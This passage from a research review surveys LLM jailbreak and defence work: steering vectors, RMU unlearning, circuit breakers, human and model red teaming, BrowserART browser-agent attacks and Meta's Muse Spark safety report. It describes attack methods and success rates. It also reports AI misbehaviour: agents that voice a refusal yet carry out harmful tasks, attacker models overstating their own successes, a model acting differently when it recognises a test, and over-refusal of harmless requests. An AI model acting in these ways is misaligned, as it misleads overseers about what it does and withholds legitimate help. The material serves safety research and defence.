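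| Control | No attack | Handwritten jailbreak | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 99% | 98% / 65% | 98% / 16% |
| Addition | 86% / 99% | 95% / 78% | 92% / 81% |
| Piece-wise | 88% / 99% | 96% / 84% | 92% / 83% |

Under the GCG attack, piece-wise control raised refusals of harmful requests from 16% to 83% but lowered compliance with harmless requests from 98% to 92%. Without an attack, it gave no extra protection and lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 88%. The piece-wise operator did better than addition, as expected from the geometry, but only by two percentage points under GCG.

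The main objection is that the suffix was fixed in advance rather than optimised against the controlled model, so the attack was not adaptive. An attacker with the weights could run GCG with the control switched on and add a loss term that lowers the harmfulness score. If the score changed sign, the piece-wise operator would push the model towards compliance. The 83% result therefore shows that the method can counteract a known suffix, but does not measure how well it would work against an attacker who knew about the defence.

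Attackers can use steering too. Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with none of 500 harmful requests. When the researchers added a vector for happiness, it complied with all of them. With a vector for sadness, it still complied with none. This attack requires access to the model's internal activations, so it mainly threatens models with public weights.

Another experiment suggested that steering could suppress particular content. A Llama-2 13B model completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word, but 37.9% after researchers subtracted a vector for memorised text. Its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

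### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak can extract it. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test of unlearning and an unlearning method based on RepE. Wang was thirtieth of the paper's 57 authors.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge that precedes or is closely related to the dangerous material, because publishing questions on the material itself would help attackers. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

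The unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces useless representations at one fairly early layer. Let $h(t)$ be the original model's representation of token $t$ at that layer and $h'(t)$ the updated model's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{hazardous text}}{\mathbb{E}} \lVert h'(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \underset{\text{ordinary text}}{\mathbb{E}} \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert^2,$$

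where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, $c$ is a scaling factor, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term drives every hazardous token towards the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers struggle to process. The second keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. Training changes only three layers. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub documents, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

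A model that guesses scores 25% on WMDP. MMLU, in the last column, is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% |

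Li and colleagues also tested three older unlearning methods on Zephyr, which did much more damage to general ability than RMU and removed less hazardous knowledge. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 biology questions that the researchers had judged too sensitive to release. It reduced overall MMLU scores only slightly, but the losses were larger in subjects close to the hazardous material. The models lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The researchers suggest giving vetted users access to the original model.

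It is less clear that RMU removed the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' representations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. GCG extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, but this test used just two prompts. The authors suspected that RMU might hide knowledge more than erase it, because it changes so few layers.

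A later analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, supports that suspicion. It found that RMU works mostly by flooding the model's internal vectors with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. This requires access to the model's internals, so RMU could still protect a closed model, which was its authors' main intended use, but it is a weak safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download.

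RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on both models tested, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. Wang was not an author. Many different attacks can lead to the same harmful answer, so the defence targets the representations that produce the answer and does not need examples of the attacks.

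RMU's random target takes a lot of tuning. The circuit breaker method instead trains the model so that its new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two, and it has no further effect once the similarity reaches zero. A second loss, as in RMU, preserves representations of harmless text. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers, so that the model would learn what to do after its refusal had failed.

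Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, and hardly changed the model's conversation score. GCG succeeded 11.2% of the time against Mistral-7B with circuit breakers and 7.8% of the time against R2D2, a model trained against GCG. The plain-language attack PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time against the Mistral model and 59.9% of the time against R2D2. The two models had different earlier training, but these results fit the claim that circuit breakers generalise better to new attacks.

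Later tests contradicted the paper's strongest claims. It reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for attacks that alter the input vectors directly instead of choosing real tokens. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% after a few simple changes to such an attack. This attack requires the model's weights, and Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. But human red teamers later got past both circuit breakers and RMU in ordinary conversation.

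### How well steering works

RepE's early demonstrations used concepts and models that its authors had chosen, and later studies tested steering more broadly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts with two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and these judgements gave a combined score from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Adding the difference between the average representations of positive and negative examples scored 0.239, and LAT scored 0.127.

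LAT did better at detecting concepts, but the plain difference of averages beat it there too. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LAT, because Wu and colleagues paired examples at random, while the RepE paper got better results from pairs that differed only in the concept. Prompting also had an advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but steering still has to compete with it because developers would otherwise use prompting. One new method, which learns to detect and steer a concept together, came closer to fine-tuning, with a score of 0.543.

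*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders, another steering method that had done badly on AxBench. These networks break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With better labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, steering with them worked nearly as well as fine-tuning but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had first filtered for features that looked easy to steer, so the result applies more to good features than to typical ones.

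Steering that works on average can also fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the model's average preference for the intended answer but moved 29% to 43% of test examples the wrong way. On the hardest datasets, about half moved the wrong way. Steering worked better when the differences between paired representations pointed in similar directions. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), examined this similarity again, along with how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate. Developers could use these measures to reject a poor vector before applying it.

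A vector that steers the intended behaviour successfully can also change other behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods, including LAT, to steer three small open models on refusal, bias or hallucination, and measured the effect on other behaviour. Removing refusals was the easiest change, though LAT was poor at it. Removing them often made the models more sycophantic, and in some cases worse at moral judgements. Across the experiments, measures of social behaviour worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Reasoning ability hardly changed.

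Applying a vector only to prompts that resemble a chosen condition reduced these side effects but did not eliminate them. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, partly because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. RepE's piece-wise operator was meant to avoid this problem.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes the average difference between a model's representations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Adding this vector to a model's representations as it runs can cause misaligned behaviour in areas unrelated to that task.

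Leading laboratories have studied steering, but that is not evidence that they steer the models they sell. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers published a test of steering as a way to reduce social bias, and Wu and colleagues cite it as finding that stronger steering harms a model's abilities. Given the AxBench results, a developer who wants to control ordinary behaviour has little reason to choose steering over a prompt or fine-tuning.

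## Red teaming by people, by models and of whole products, 2024 to 2026

By mid-2024, developers of defences such as circuit breakers were reporting attack success rates close to zero. They had mostly measured these rates with automated attacks that send a single message, although real users can continue the conversation. At Scale AI, Wang worked on tests that more closely resembled actual use.

### People against the new defences

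For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wang was seventh of the nine authors. The red teamers worked only through a chat window, where they could choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. They could not see the weights or edit the model's earlier replies.

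Red teamers tried 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of an answer, a second started afresh. If a reviewer rejected the result, a third took over. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

| Attack success rate | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
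| Human red teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG alone | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

Latent adversarial training hardens a model against disturbances to its representations, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet, a proprietary model from the company Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breakers. Its scores of zero come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's message). The automated attacks ranked the defences inaccurately. They made Cygnet look safer than the public circuit breaker model, but people broke Cygnet more often.

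The cause of the gap between people and programs is harder to identify. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while every automated attack had only one. Li and colleagues did not test people who were limited to a single message, so the results do not separate human skill from the effect of a longer conversation. Human red teaming also cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, though a real attacker may care about one request and spend far more than 30 minutes on it. The models had no input or output filters, which a company could add, and some red teamers complained that the models refused harmless questions.

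The red teamers also attacked a model trained with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. The researchers turned 43 of WMDP's biosecurity questions into open-ended questions and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, yet they extracted answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. Their success rate was lower than against any of the defences in the table, and the researchers suspect that an attacker may need expertise to do better. Earlier evidence that RMU leaves knowledge in place had depended on access to the model's internals, but these red teamers needed only a chat window, which makes RMU a doubtful safeguard for closed models too.

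### Refusal in chat and in a browser

A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email may still send one when given a browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks. Wang was the last and corresponding author. The researchers wrote 46 of the tasks and adapted the rest from HarmBench and a similar benchmark.

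Each task has a chat version and a browser version. If the chat version asks for a plan, the browser version may ask the agent to email the plan to someone. The harm lies in what the agent writes in 47 tasks and in what it does in 53, such as repeatedly trying to log in to another person's account. The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks. The remaining tasks needed the real internet or other existing sites, so an author watched the agent and could step in.

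Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and attempted 74% as a browser agent. The table gives results for five of the eight agents. The attack rows include tasks the agent had already attempted when asked directly.

| Share of tasks attempted | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 74% | 13% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
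| With a fixed GCG suffix | 89% | 20% | 30% | 14% | 17% |
| Reworded by people | 98% | 63% | 70% | 40% | 73% |
| Any of five methods | 100% | 66% | 75% | 41% | 75% |

One possible explanation is that an agent reads far more text than a chatbot, including web pages and a record of its own actions. To test this, Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant, so the length of the text alone does not explain the change. They suggest that refusal training contains few examples of harmful browser tasks.

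Some agents wrote that they could not help and then carried on with the task, so a refusal phrase is poor evidence that an agent has stopped.

The study counts harmful attempts even if they would have failed on a real website, and GPT-4o, the judge, produced both false positives and false negatives. All the results come from one agent framework because a second failed on harmless tasks. These weaknesses could hardly account for GPT-4o's rise of 62 percentage points, but they make small differences between the more resistant agents uncertain.

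The study later appeared at the ICLR conference as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar result by another group, whose web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the same model always refused when used on its own. Researchers still use BrowserART. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), for instance, adapts it to teams of agents.

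### Models as red teamers

Human red teamers are expensive, and the capable language models that could replace them normally refuse to help. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), with Wang again as last author, first got a model to take part in red teaming. An experienced red teamer did this once, in a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same conversation then worked on nearly every other model they tried. The exceptions were an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept going back to refusing, and DeepSeek-R1, which misunderstood its role.

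The attacking model plans an approach and talks to the target for several turns, then GPT-4o judges whether the attack succeeded. After a failure, the attacker reviews the conversation and tries again, with its earlier failures still in context. This feedback matters because no attacker found a useful attack in the first round. When the researchers let attackers judge their own attacks, the attackers claimed too many successes. An attacker might also learn to satisfy GPT-4o, so a separate judge, OpenAI's o3, checked every success before it counted.

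Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, about as often as human experts did. In Scale AI's earlier published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91%, compared with 98% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. The best model attacker against it, o3, reached 60.5%, and some existing attacks did better. Attackers could try each of nine strategies, eight of them written by people, for up to ten rounds, so a single request could take as many as 90 conversations.

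Kritz and colleagues also had each model try to jailbreak a copy of itself, using 50 requests that mostly concerned weapons, hacking and other crimes. Over 12 months, the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. They call this a developing vulnerability. But the rate depends on the model's skill at attacking as well as on its safeguards, so a more capable model may jailbreak its copy more often even if its safeguards are no weaker.

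*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that ordinary reasoning models can plan and carry out jailbreaks with only a system prompt to direct them. Such automated attacks no longer require a specialist.

### The 2025 roadmap

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argued that red teaming research as a whole was prioritizing the wrong problems. This position paper is the fullest statement of Wang's views as first author, though he wrote it with four colleagues at Scale AI. Wang and his colleagues distinguish between a model (the trained network), a product (the application built on it) and a system (the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings).

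Wang and colleagues argue that what counts as harm depends on the product. A tool for novelists may reasonably write scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. They therefore want red teamers to prioritise testing whether a product breaks its own safety specification, with a clear task and measure of success, over testing it against abstract ethical principles or social biases. If the developer has no stated policy, red teamers should infer a plausible one. They should also look for harms that the specification fails to cover.

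Wang and colleagues ask researchers to justify their threat model, meaning what they assume an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker has a limited number of tries against a closed model, because the company may patch the flaw or ban the account. By this standard, the 90 conversations allowed in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* are generous. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and a few steps are generally enough to break its safeguards, so a gradient search such as GCG is a roundabout way to attack an open model. Wang and colleagues still see a use for white-box tests by developers who want a closed model to be as robust as possible.

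For chatbots, they prioritize long conversations over single messages, because filters can catch single messages more easily. For voice assistants, they object to tests that rely on synthetic speech, because these miss accents, interruptions and background noise.

They also warn against trusting scores. A red team that tries one jailbreak that works and then stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. One answer with instructions for a biological weapon may also matter more than a hundred minor violations.

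The argument about systems is that refusal has to work every time only where a single answer could be catastrophic. Many other harms require repeated help, which gives the company time to act. It can classify whole conversations instead of single messages, ban users who keep making harmful requests, and patch a new jailbreak before many people exploit it. If a small share of users make most of the harmful requests, bans could prevent much of the harm even when the model's refusals are weak. Red teams should also attack the monitoring by trying to complete a harmful task unnoticed.

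*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar case, but it proposes red teaming a system at every stage, from first idea to retirement, while the roadmap concentrates on products in use.

Access is the most serious practical problem for this programme. When the red team controls the safeguards, Wang and colleagues recommend testing each one separately as well as together, since a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another. Outsiders lack that control. They also cannot inspect a company's monitoring, and if they test a live product they risk a ban for behaving like attackers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), limited access and transparency often make such testing less effective. To follow the roadmap, academics would need a company's cooperation or an imitation of its system.

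A company's specification may also be too lenient, in which case a product could pass every test and still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues accept that research on risks to society may need an independent standard of harm, but they point out that people disagree about what such a standard should forbid. This is a good reply for erotica or political content but a much weaker one for biological weapons, since few people would dispute that a model should refuse to help with them.

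Bans also don't help once anyone can download a model and run it privately. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning can remove such a model's guardrails, but its proposals are mostly for products that a company controls. Even in those products, an attacker may be able to fool the monitor, as happened with the detectors for image classifiers.

### Testing Muse Spark and Meta AI

At Meta, Wang could test one of the company's own deployed products. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives separate results for the Muse Spark model and for Meta AI, the product that adds a system prompt, tools and safeguards against misuse to it. The red team used Meta's own content policy to decide what counted as a violation, as the roadmap recommends.

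The main jailbreak test used 202 harmful behaviours and an improved version of StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark. The team applied attacks in order of strength. A public GCG suffix was among the weakest. The final rates come from attacks that language models adapted over several turns. The team added a two-part judge because up to 30% of high scores had been false positives.

| Attack success rate | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
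|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, improved version | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Cyber misuse in chat | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| AgentHarm | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Cyber misuse by agents | 2.4% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| AgentDojo | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4 against single messages and fell behind only against the multi-turn attackers, which fits what Li and colleagues had found with human attackers. With 202 behaviours, chance could move a rate near 45% by about seven percentage points either way. The order of Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 is therefore uncertain, but chance doesn't explain Gemini's much higher rate.

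Meta AI did worse than the bare model on this test. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time at first and 52.0% after Meta changed the system prompt, so the original prompt had evidently weakened refusals that held in the bare model. The remaining gap of 7.4 points is small enough to be partly chance, but Meta AI's additional safeguards gave no visible protection here.

This result supports the roadmap's claim that red teamers must test the product, because nobody could have predicted 63% from the model's 44.6%. But it also shows that the layers around a model can make it less safe. The roadmap relies largely on monitoring and bans, and a success rate for separate requests does not measure how soon a company would notice a persistent attacker. In the one example of rapid response, an outside team of human red teamers found a handful of valid jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in the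 product before launch.

On cyber misuse, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the product, Meta AI, than against the model, Muse Spark (8.2% versus 9.0%). But Meta AI also wrongly refused more harmless requests about cybersecurity. It refused 17.6% of them in its Thinking mode and 30.3% in its default Instant mode, while Muse Spark refused 11.0%. That is a large increase in wrongful refusals for an improvement of less than one point, though the safeguards may also stop misuse that this test did not cover.

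The agent results are mixed. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful multi-step tasks, and Muse Spark complied most often of the four models. But the two that complied least, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also refused harmless tasks most often, at 20.9% and 16.5%, compared with 6.8% for Muse Spark. Some of their advantage may therefore come from general caution. Muse Spark was clearly the weakest on AgentDojo, which measures resistance to prompt injection. Meta treats most of the agent results as a baseline for future products, because the tests assume that an attacker can use connected third-party tools to carry out multi-step plans, which Meta AI did not allow at the time.

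Comparisons between companies need care. Meta tested the other three models through cloud services, so the results leave out any extra safeguards in their developers' own apps. Claude Opus 4.6 could adjust how much it reasoned, even at its high setting. Meta AI's figures apply only to the time around launch, because Meta updates the product often. Meta also left out attacks that fine-tune the model, on the grounds that users do not have the weights.

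Muse Spark may also have behaved differently because it recognised some of the tests, a problem the roadmap had warned about. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In Meta's own checks, suspicion of being tested appeared in the model's output in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with public materials.
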